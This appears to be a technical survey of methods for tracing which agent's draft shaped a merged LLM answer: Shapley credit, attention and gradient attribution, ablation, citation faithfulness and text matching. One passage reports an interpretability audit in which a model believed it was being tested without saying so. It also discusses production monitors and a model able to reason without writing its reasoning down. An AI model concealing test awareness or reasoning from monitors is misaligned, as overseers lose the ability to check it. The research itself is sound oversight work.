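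This produces a logical formula for every point. If agents A and B together led to a medical diagnosis and agent C reached it separately, the formula is "(A and B) or C". The program computes Shapley values from the formula, which it treats as a prediction of what every combination of agents would produce. If the diagnosis has a value of 10, C gets 6.67, and A and B get 1.67 each.

The program also discards any route that contains a shorter one. Suppose draft B repeats a claim from draft A and the synthesizer reads both. One route goes from A directly to the synthesizer, and another goes through B. The program discards the longer route, so A and the synthesizer split the credit and B gets none. This is more useful for finding an error's origin than giving A and B equal shares, but it depends on the analyzer detecting that B took the claim from A. If the analyzer labels B's claim as new, A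 and B get equal shares.

Jiang and colleagues tested the single-run method on 50 medical questions that three agents answered in separate parts. Computing exact Shapley values meant scoring all seven combinations of agents, which took an average of 95.9 calls per question. Leave-one-out took 54.8 calls, and the single-run method took 13.7. The single-run method also ranked the agents more like the exact values did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. In a test with four agents, exact values took 207 calls, while the single-run method took 13.8 and had a correlation of 0.67.

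The analysis repeatedly mishandled duplicate findings. In one case, two agents identified the same skin infection, but the analysis credited only one. The other received no credit for the finding because it stated the diagnosis outright, while the marking criterion said that the symptoms "may indicate" the infection.

Jiang and colleagues checked the analyzer by testing 160 of the links it had found. For each link, they removed every mention of the source statements from an agent's input, kept everything else, and had the agent write its message three more times. The linked statement appeared in 96% of messages written from the original input and 2% of those written after the removal. When they reworded the input without removing anything, the figure stayed at 96%. So most of the links were real, though the test can't show how many links the analyzer missed.

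Changing the analyzer changed the links substantially. Four other models ranked the agents much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, but their links overlapped with Gemini's by only 6% to 55%, partly because one model may record as a single step what another splits in two. The method therefore seems more reliable for identifying which agent mattered than for reconstructing the exact path of a claim.

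### Grouping similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan computed exact Shapley values for documents used in a summary, a task close to merging drafts. For each of 48 questions about Amazon products, they used the eight most relevant customer reviews. GPT-4o summarized each of the 255 possible combinations of these reviews, then scored each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how much useful information it covered. Each question took 1,275 calls and cost about $1.30. For a question about the quality of a wireless controller, the reviews' shares added up to 9.0 and ranged from 0.17, for a review mostly about fast shipping, to 1.83.

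To reduce computation, Ye and Yoganarasimhan group reviews by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their program treats each group as one document and divides the group's share equally among its members. With six groups, it needs only 63 combinations. One setting used 60% of the computation and gave shares that differed from the exact ones by 11.9% on average. A much coarser setting used 2% of the computation, and its shares differed by 26.5%.

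Simple rules did worse by this measure. Shares based on each review's relevance to the question were off by 31.9%, and an equal split was off by 158%. The second figure is misleading because a small error becomes a large percentage when a review's true share is near zero. Measured in points, the two rules were about equally inaccurate. Their average errors were 0.34 and 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the coarse grouping.

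Grouping by embedding probably suits reviews better than drafts. Two drafts that differ in one figure would have almost identical embeddings, so the program could put a correct draft and a wrong one in the same group and give them equal credit. Grouping drafts by claim is safer for tracing an error.

### Choosing what to divide

In the A, B and C example, U was the probability of one claim. All three studies instead divided a quality score, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose the claim in A and B is false, and C contains good advice. An evaluator gives the answer 4 points for C's advice, which appears whenever C is in the prompt, and subtracts 2 points if the answer includes the false claim. By linearity, C's share is 4, and A and B each get −2 × 0.40 = −0.8. C now ranks first, although it had no effect on the claim. If the evaluator mistakes the claim for a useful detail and adds 2 points,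 A and B each get 0.8 for introducing an error.

A checker could also measure how similar each new answer is to the original, but this would favour whichever draft supplied most of the wording. A wrong sales figure may be only a few characters in a long report, so the draft it came from could get almost no credit. The best measure for tracing a particular claim is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model does not report probabilities, the checker can use the fraction of regenerated answers that contain the claim. Quality scores are better suited to deciding which agents to keep or whom to pay.

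Different ways of estimating what each agent added to the same score can rank the agents differently. On another set of medical questions, Jiang and colleagues compared their single-run shares with the loss in score when they removed an agent and reran the workflow. The single-run method gave 39% of the credit to the agent that gathered the facts of the case, 38% to the one that assessed risk and 22% to the one that recommended what to do next. In the reruns, the agent that made the recommendation accounted for 78% of the losses, the fact-gatherer for 15% and the risk assessor for 5%. Later agents may have reconstructed the missing facts and risks, which would make the earlier agents look unimportant in a rerun even though the original answer used their work.

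## Reading influence from attention and other internal signals

Measuring influence by removing drafts requires running the model again on prompts the synthesizer never received. The model already calculated how much weight to give each word of the drafts during the original run, and reading those attention weights takes almost no extra computation. They would be a convenient measure of influence if they were reliable.

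### What an attention weight measures

A model has many attention heads, and each one computes its own weights. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 1,024. Each head's weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each earlier token's value (the stored numbers that carry the token's information) by that token's weight and adds up the results.

A high attention weight can have little effect if the value it multiplies is small. A weight of 0.6 on a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 5 contributes 0.5. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a paper on shortening prompts, notes that accounting for the size of the values solves only part of the problem, because it ignores the rest of the network. Later layers can amplify or cancel a head's contribution.

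An attention weight can also point to the wrong draft. When the model reads draft B after draft A, it mixes information from A into what it stores for B's words, so a head that attends to a word in B may be picking up information from A.

The attention weights also don't depend on which token the model ends up sampling, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Suppose draft A gives sales of 12 million, draft B gives 14 million, and the synthesizer is about to write A's figure with probability 0.5 or B's with probability 0.4. It would probably attend to both drafts, and the weights at that point would be the same whichever figure it wrote.

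In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, using text classifiers much smaller than today's models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that the weights predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the original weights can still be meaningful even if other weights give the same output.

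More recent evidence suggests that attention matters in some heads, but that average attention is a poor guide to influence. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined four open models on 50 ways a translation can depend on context. Making certain heads attend more to the relevant words improved the translations. But average attention to those words did not track how well a model translated, perhaps because several heads can perform the same function.

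### Averaging over all the heads

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with averaged attention in their 2024 tests. They averaged each token's attention weight over every head and layer, then summed the weights in each sentence. The scores were nearly as good as ContextCite's with Llama-3-8B but poor with Phi-3-mini, so good results on one model don't show that the method will work on another.

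One likely reason is that only a few heads do the copying. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", which concentrate on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. They usually make up less than 5% of all heads. Suppose the model is copying from draft A, and 5% of the heads put 0.9 of their attention on A and none on draft B. The other 95% put 0.05 on A and 0.15 on B for unrelated reasons. Average attention is then about 0.09 for A and 0.14 for B, so B ranks above A even though the model is copying from A.

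### Learning which heads to count

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry propose, gives each head its own coefficient. It learns these coefficients from deletions, once for each model:

1. Collect about 2,000 prompts with the model's answers, and choose sentences in the answers to trace.
2. For each prompt, block attention to a random half or so of the source tokens, and record the probability of the original sentence. Do this 32 times with different tokens.
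3. For each head and each source, add up the head's weights on the source's tokens, and average this total over the tokens of the sentence.
4. Multiply each head's result by its coefficient and add up all the heads to get the source's score.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the total score of the unblocked sources rises and falls with the log-odds of the sentence as closely as possible.
6. To trace a new answer, repeat only steps 3 and 4, with the coefficients fixed.

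In symbols, the score of source s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s), with Aₕ(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ aₕ(t, j).

Here θₕ is the coefficient of head h, m is the number of tokens in the sentence, and aₕ(t, j) is the weight that head h gives to source token t when the model computes token j of the sentence. Training starts with all the coefficients equal, which makes the formula equivalent to averaging attention across heads. In the example above, draft A would rank first if the other 95% of heads had coefficients near zero.

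The useful heads differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly, so coefficients learned on one model can't simply be reused on another.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and writes that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attends to those three numbers in the report. Averaged attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

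Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each, using the top-k drop and the LDS described earlier. AT2 matched ContextCite run with many deletions, and it consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself. This is encouraging for merging, where nobody is likely to have a large training set.

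The test closest to merging drafts used whole passages as sources. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with several passages, only two of which are needed to answer it. Llama's answers improved when it was asked again with only the passages that AT2 scored highest, and they improved more than when the passages were chosen using 32 deletions. But the unneeded passages in HotpotQA are distractors, whereas drafts usually all address the same question and repeat one another.

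AT2's scores can rank drafts, but they don't estimate how far the probability would fall if a draft were missing, because its training objective is correlation, which ignores scale. By contrast, a ContextCite score of 2 means a change of about 2 in the log-odds.

### When the training pays for itself

Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one pass. That includes the time to recompute the attention weights, which is needed because many systems use FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention that never stores them.

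ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per answer, so using AT2 instead saves enough compute to offset its training after roughly 2,000 answers. For whole drafts, leave-one-out is a closer competitor. It needs only five passes for four drafts, so AT2 would take about 14,000 answers to offset its training. AT2 therefore makes more sense for a service that traces every answer down to the sentence than for someone investigating one bad report.

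Like ContextCite, AT2 simply adds up separate effects, so it has the same trouble with drafts that repeat each other.

When drafts A and B both contain a claim, deletion cannot show which one the model read it from. Attention might still help, for example if the copying heads attended mostly to A's version. That would be suggestive at best, since B's stored values may include information from A. AT2's tests can't show whether this interpretation of attention is right, because they use deletion results as the correct answer.

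### Adding up the score of a whole draft

AT2 scores are sums over tokens, so a draft's score is the total for its sentences, which favours long drafts. Suppose every token in the drafts gets 0.0002 attention whatever the model is writing, and a sentence containing the claim gets an extra 0.10. For simplicity, the table counts attention from a single head.

| Draft | Tokens | Contains the claim | Total | Average per token | Total minus usual level |
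|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | No | 0.16 | 0.00020 | 0 |
| B | 200 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.00070 | 0.10 |
| C | 2,000 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.10 |

Draft A has a higher total score than draft B, even though A doesn't contain the claim and B does. The obvious correction is to average over tokens, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does to turn token scores into sentence scores. This works for sentences because their lengths are broadly similar, but averaging over whole drafts creates the opposite bias, against long drafts. Draft C also contains the claim, but its average is barely higher than A's because the claim is one sentence among many.

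The last column subtracts the attention each draft usually gets, which a checker can estimate from unrelated sentences in the same answer. Subtracting this works in the example, but it would also hide a draft that influenced the whole answer. Looking at the highest-scoring sentence in each draft is a simpler safeguard, and it gives the checker a place to start reading.

AT2's learned coefficients should reduce this problem by discounting heads whose attention has no effect. But small errors per token can still add up over a long draft, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for long and short sources.

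Position can also distort the total. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first tokens of the prompt. The first draft may get some of this leftover attention. The total also favors later drafts, because the model's representations of them include information from earlier drafts.

Reordering the drafts shows how much their position affects the scores, as it does for deletion scores. A change in the scores does not prove them wrong, because the synthesizer may rely more on drafts in certain positions.

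### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the probability of a sentence would change if the numbers representing a source token changed very slightly. The usual score adds up the absolute sizes of these changes over all the tokens in a source. Computing this score takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many drafts there are.

The score ignores signs, so a draft that made the sentence less likely can score the same as one that made it more likely. Every token also adds a positive amount to its draft's score, so long drafts again tend to score higher. Two drafts that make the same claim can both score low here too, because if the model is already 90% likely to repeat the claim, a slight change to either draft may barely affect that probability.

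Some methods multiply attention weights by gradients, so that a weight counts only if changing it would affect the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this as an improvement on raw attention. For generated text, however, the calculation has to go through the answer token by token.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one token depends on others. This could in principle help with overlapping drafts, but it is slow, taking 1,230 seconds for 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each. Splitting the input into overlapping windows cut the time to 690 seconds but lowered the method's accuracy score from 0.58 to 0.54. Four drafts of 1,000 tokens each would be about twice as long as those inputs, and windows could separate drafts that the synthesizer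 was comparing.

### Changes in the whole distribution

Leave-one-out normally uses only the probabilities of the tokens the synthesizer wrote. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, uses the probabilities of every token the synthesizer might have written. The method removes one sentence from the context, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that sentence at each point in the answer, and adds up the differences.

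The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It runs from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have nothing in common.

Suppose again that draft A gives sales of 12 million, draft B gives 14 million, and the synthesizer wrote "12". With both drafts, it writes "12" with probability 0.6 and "14" with probability 0.4. These probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9 without A, and 0.9 and 0.1 without B.

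| Draft removed | Leave-one-out score | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 0.21 bits |
| B | −0.41 | 0.09 bits |

ARC-JSD gives both drafts positive scores, although B made the written figure less likely. A positive score can therefore help find a draft that influenced the synthesizer even though its answer was not used, but it does not show that B was a source of the figure. Computing the leave-one-out score from the same runs avoids this mistake.

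The divergence at each token also shows which words depended on the source. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", removing the relevant sentence changed the probabilities most at "two".

Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with, including ContextCite. However, they counted a method as correct when its top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marked as evidence for the answer, so a method could lose marks for correctly identifying a different sentence that the model had used.

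ARC-JSD also needs one pass per sentence. The longest dataset in its paper has about 94 sentences per context, so ARC-JSD needs roughly three times as many passes there as ContextCite with 32 deletions, and about a third as many as ContextCite with 256 deletions.

When every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest labelling the answer "low-evidence", reasoning that the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. This is risky with drafts, because drafts that match each other can all score low. A checker should run the no-draft control before concluding that the synthesizer ignored the drafts.

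### Changing the model's internal values

Activation patching alters the internal signals themselves. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. When the model is merging drafts, for example, the two versions could differ only in a sales figure in draft B. If copying the values stored for that figure changes the figure in the answer, the model was using that stored information.

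Patching can locate the layers and heads that carried the figure. But if the only question is whether draft B mattered, the substitution test described earlier is much simpler.

Li and colleagues ran related but cruder experiments. They ranked attention heads by how much their output changed when the most relevant sentence was missing, then switched off the top ten. This changed the model's responses by 2.23 on their divergence measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, although the random sets varied widely (±0.76).

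In another test, on 200 questions, they weakened the five highest-ranked heads and other components whenever those components seemed not to be helping. The share of answers that contradicted a correct sentence in the context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened random components. So these components affect how the model uses its context, but the results don't show which passage it used.

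The studies of these methods used articles, retrieved passages or a model's own reasoning, and none used merged drafts from several models or agents. The methods differ in the access they require.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | Attention weights | Less than one pass |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and blocking of attention during training | Less than half a pass, after training |
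| Gradients | The model's weights and enough memory for a backward pass | One forward and one backward pass |
| ARC-JSD | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | One pass per source, plus the original |
| Patching or switching off heads | Reading and changing internal values | At least one pass per component tested |

Closed commercial models generally don't expose their attention or other internal signals. Researchers can run an open model on the same drafts instead, but its attention shows only how the open model processes them.

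### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach tries to describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation (the list of numbers the model holds at some point in its processing) into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activation.

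This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

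Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work more priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

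Lindsey also gives a reason written records may become less useful for tracing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A synthesizer with that ability could compare four drafts and choose between them without writing down any of the comparison.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so a checker whose synthesizer is an open model could try the method on a merge. If the description of the model's activity just before a sales figure mentioned the second report, the checker would have good reason to remove or alter that report first. The checker would still need to rerun the merge with that change, because a description can include information that was present in the model's activity but didn't affect the figure.

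## Citations and text matching

A checker who can't rerun the merge or look inside the model may still have the drafts and the final answer. The checker can then trace it with little effort, either by following any citations to the drafts or by searching the drafts for text that matches the answer's sentences.

### Citing during or after writing

The synthesizer can cite drafts as it writes. The program numbers the drafts and prompts the synthesizer to put a draft's number after each statement it takes from that draft. The synthesizer predicts the number like any other token, so nothing in the software ensures that it matches the draft the synthesizer used. Alternatively, the synthesizer writes without citations, and a later step adds a source to the finished text wherever it finds one that fits.

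The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) classifies 58% of the methods that use outside evidence as retrieving it before writing and 18% as looking for it afterward. Another 20% use evidence that is already in the input, as drafts are.

The citation agent that Anthropic described in 2025 adds citations after the report is written. These citations link to source documents but don't identify the sub-agent that supplied a fact. Anthropic also had a model grade the reports on five criteria, including whether the cited sources matched the claims, but none covered whether the lead agent had used those sources.

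Adding citations after an answer is written can serve readers well. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing on four datasets, nearly always using Llama-3.1-8B. On ALCE, a question-answering dataset, the most elaborate method that cited afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart that cited during writing included 37%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the reference citations (27% against 74%). Averaged over all datasets and methods, human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. These measures test whether the citations are good evidence, not whether the model used the cited sources.

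### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. They call a correct citation *faithful* if the model received the document and the document causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin", citing two documents. The second document praises Berlin's nightlife, so citing it is incorrect. The first states that Berlin is the capital, so citing it is correct, but the citation is faithful only if the model took its answer from that document. The model may instead have generated the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. A reader cannot tell which happened because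 the text is the same either way.

Wallat and colleagues consider citations added after writing unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. Their concern is fair, but such citations can still name the right draft. If an invented sales figure in the answer appears in only one draft, a search for that figure will find the draft it came from. The checker still needs other evidence to know that the citation is right.

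Their definition also excludes a kind of citation that helps a checker find errors. If the synthesizer misreads a draft's revenue figures, as in the earlier example, and cites that draft, the citation is incorrect and therefore unfaithful under the definition, even though it leads the checker to the misread passage.

### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset and five Wikipedia passages per question. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again.

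When the phrase was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage for it in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the 63 to 70% of new answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues shows only how often a few copied words could attract a citation, and it had no control run without those words. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

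Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the following procedure:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and have it end every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
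3. Ask again with the same prompt, find the matching sentence in the new answer, and record whether it now cites the altered passage.
4. Find out how often the model cites that passage without the planted words, and subtract this rate.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

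In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable token, so it repeats its original answer. The control matters more when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the control rate is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that were already cited. The rate after planting is 79 to 90%, which would look like severe post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

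The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered passage in the main version. It also includes three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
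| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On Wikipedia data, Khan and Bhuyan report that about one in seven of the original model's citations was unfaithful. Pooling the three datasets gives 145 unfaithful citations out of 1,123, or closer to one in eight.

Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers did not measurably improve the citations. This is unsurprising, since such a reward does not encourage a model to name the right source. They would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. But they gave the agents fixed passages and turned off search, so agents that choose their own evidence might behave differently.

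"Unfaithful" is also a stronger word than this test justifies. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article the first time, even though four words were later enough to redirect the citation. A citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalized if the model already knew the answer. Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible explanation for a moved citation. The planted passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

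The finding is still a problem for merged drafts, which often share phrases without anyone planting them. If matching wording influences citations this easily, the synthesizer may cite the draft whose wording is closest to its own sentence, even if the claim came from another draft.

### What triggers a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to cite. They asked it simple factual questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then used activation patching, described earlier, to find which internal values made the model more likely to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

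In one case, the model had to name the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document contained the answer, Kampala. Changing the values stored for "Uganda" in the question, without changing the question's wording, could switch the citation on or off. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the same name occurs in the document, and this mark seems to help trigger the citation. The values stored for the answer itself were not among the most important, although they should have been if citing depended mainly on where the answer came from.

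van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while hardly affecting the answers. Multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying a stricter selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. This suggests that citing is partly separate from answering, at least in one small model from 2024 on questions about single facts. A synthesizer that relied on matching names would have trouble choosing which draft to cite, because drafts that answer the same question usually mention the same names.

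### Training citations on the effect of removal

A reward for better citations can come from ablation. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by testing whether the statement needs the cited text and whether that text is enough on its own. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the two parts of the score are

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E),

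hold = log p(r | only E) − log p(r | C).

Their sum is log p(r | only E) − log p(r | C without E). A high sum means the model is much more likely to make the statement from the cited text alone than from the rest of the context.

SelfCite cites sentences, but the same score works for whole drafts. In the earlier example, a claim had a probability of 0.10 without drafts A and B, 0.80 with either one and 0.90 with both, and draft C had no effect. The possible citations score as follows:

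| Drafts cited | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| C | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| A, B and C | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The score is higher for citing both A and B than for citing just one, which is what a checker wants when both contain the same error. But citing C as well doesn't lower the score. More generally, the score does little to discourage a model from citing everything, so Chuang and colleagues had to control length separately. They rejected most candidates that cited more than 384 tokens, and in training they padded the shorter citations with random nearby sentences so that the model could not succeed just by citing more. Without this padding, the average citation across all the test datasets grew from 106 to 153 tokens. Precision, the share of cited text that was relevant, fell from 82.3% to 62.9% on the one dataset where they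 compared it.

The simplest way to use the score is to sample ten possible citations for each statement and keep the one that scores highest. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the citations selected this way. They started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite, and measured citation F1, which combines precision with how fully the citations support each statement. Averaged over five datasets, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. ContextCite, which scores every sentence from scratch, reached 68.9 with 256 deletions.

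The grader, GPT-4o, judged only whether the cited text supported the statement, so these gains are in correctness. The reward measures influence, so the training may well have made citations more faithful too, but Chuang and colleagues did not test that. The score can't help much when the model already knows a fact, because every citation then scores near zero.

A checker with access to token probabilities can use the same score without training anything. Computing it takes two passes through the model for each citation, one with only the cited drafts and one with only the others. A score near zero is a reason to look for other drafts that make the same claim and to run the merge with no drafts. Khan and Bhuyan also propose using their test in training, by penalizing a model whenever its citation follows planted words.

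### Matching sentences to drafts

Text matching needs nothing from the synthesizer, so a checker can use it when the answer has no citations or when the checker doesn't trust them. A program can compare an answer with its drafts in three ways. Word matching counts shared words or runs of words. Embedding matching compares the sentences' embeddings, so it can also find paraphrases but may miss a changed figure. An entailment check uses a model to test whether the draft's sentence, if true, would make the answer's sentence true.

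In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a test of sentence matching from existing summaries and answers in English and Chinese. Two word-matching methods and one embedding-matching method each picked ten candidate source sentences, and the program kept those that at least two methods had picked. GPT-4o then proposed sources from this shortlist, and eight graduate students corrected its choices and searched the documents for sources it had missed.

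The shortlist contained 77% of the sentences that the annotators finally accepted, but only about a third of the shortlisted sentences were real sources. When GPT-4o chose from the shortlist, 73% of its choices were right, compared with 59% when it searched the full text. It found 55% of the sources either way. GPT-4o's scores may be somewhat inflated, since the annotators started from its suggestions. TROVE tested models from 2024 and earlier, so current models may do better.

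### Quotation, compression and inference

TROVE also labels how each source sentence relates to the new one. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts three of these labels and trains a model to include them in its answer, along with the source sentence's number.

| Label | Meaning | Draft | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copies all or part of the source, perhaps with small changes | "Revenue rose from 10 to 12 million in 2024." | "Revenue rose from 10 to 12 million." |
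| Compression | Condenses one or more source sentences | "Revenue rose in the first quarter. It rose again in the second, third and fourth." | "Revenue rose in every quarter." |
| Inference | States something that follows from the source but is not written there | "Revenue rose from 10 to 12 million." | "Revenue rose by 20%." |

Wei and colleagues left out TROVE's fourth label, which covers rarer cases such as contradiction. The labels help a checker decide what to do next. A quotation only requires comparing the words, a compression requires looking for missing details, and an inference requires redoing the reasoning.

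Models are much worse at labelling how a sentence relates to its source than at finding the source. On TROVE, GPT-4o scored 62.7 for finding source sentences but 36.9 when the label also had to be right. Of the 672 true inferences it traced, it labelled 299 correctly and mislabelled 311 as compressions. It also mislabelled 533 quotations as compressions. Some of this confusion comes from the label definitions, since TROVE classes paraphrase as compression in one place and as quotation in another. The human annotators also agreed only moderately on the labels.

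Wei and colleagues tested 14 newer and older models, which had to write an answer and label its sources at the same time. Three human experts rated 200 answers from each model on a scale from 0 to 5. These are the ratings for four of those models and for GenProve:

| Model | Answer text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
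| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |

The answers were about equally good, but the ratings fell steeply from quotation to inference. A model got zero for any label that the reference answer used and it did not, so some of the low inference scores may reflect a wrong label on the right source, as with GPT-4o in TROVE. GenProve, which Wei and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B, also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

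GenProve scored 92.4 when it only had to name the right document, but 51.2 when the exact sentence and label also had to match the reference. Drafts are harder to tell apart than documents because they all answer the same question. GenProve's reward also measured agreement with the annotators' labels, so it provides evidence about whether a source supports the text but doesn't directly show whether the source influenced it.

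### One sentence from two drafts

Suppose two drafts describe a trial of a migraine drug:

- Draft A: "In adults under 65, the drug cut migraine days by about a third."
- Draft B: "Two of the 212 patients stopped taking it because of side effects."
- Final answer: "The drug cut migraine days by about a third, and two of the 212 patients stopped taking it because of side effects."

The final sentence has 22 words. Draft B contains 13 of them and draft A contains 10, counting "the" for both. A program that keeps only the best match would therefore choose B and miss the source of the more important claim. Splitting the sentence at "and" fixes this, because all nine words of the first clause are in A and all twelve of the second are in B.

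But the first clause contains a mistake despite its perfect match. Draft A limited the result to adults under 65, and the final answer applies it to everyone. Checking draft A's words against the final answer reveals the omission, because only nine of the thirteen appear there and the missing four are "in adults under 65". A checker should therefore compare the texts in both directions.

The two versions would probably have very similar embeddings, since most of the meaning is the same. A strict entailment check should reject the first clause, because a result for people under 65 does not establish the same result for older people. A lenient check might accept the clause. Each clause also has to be checked separately, since neither draft supports the whole sentence.

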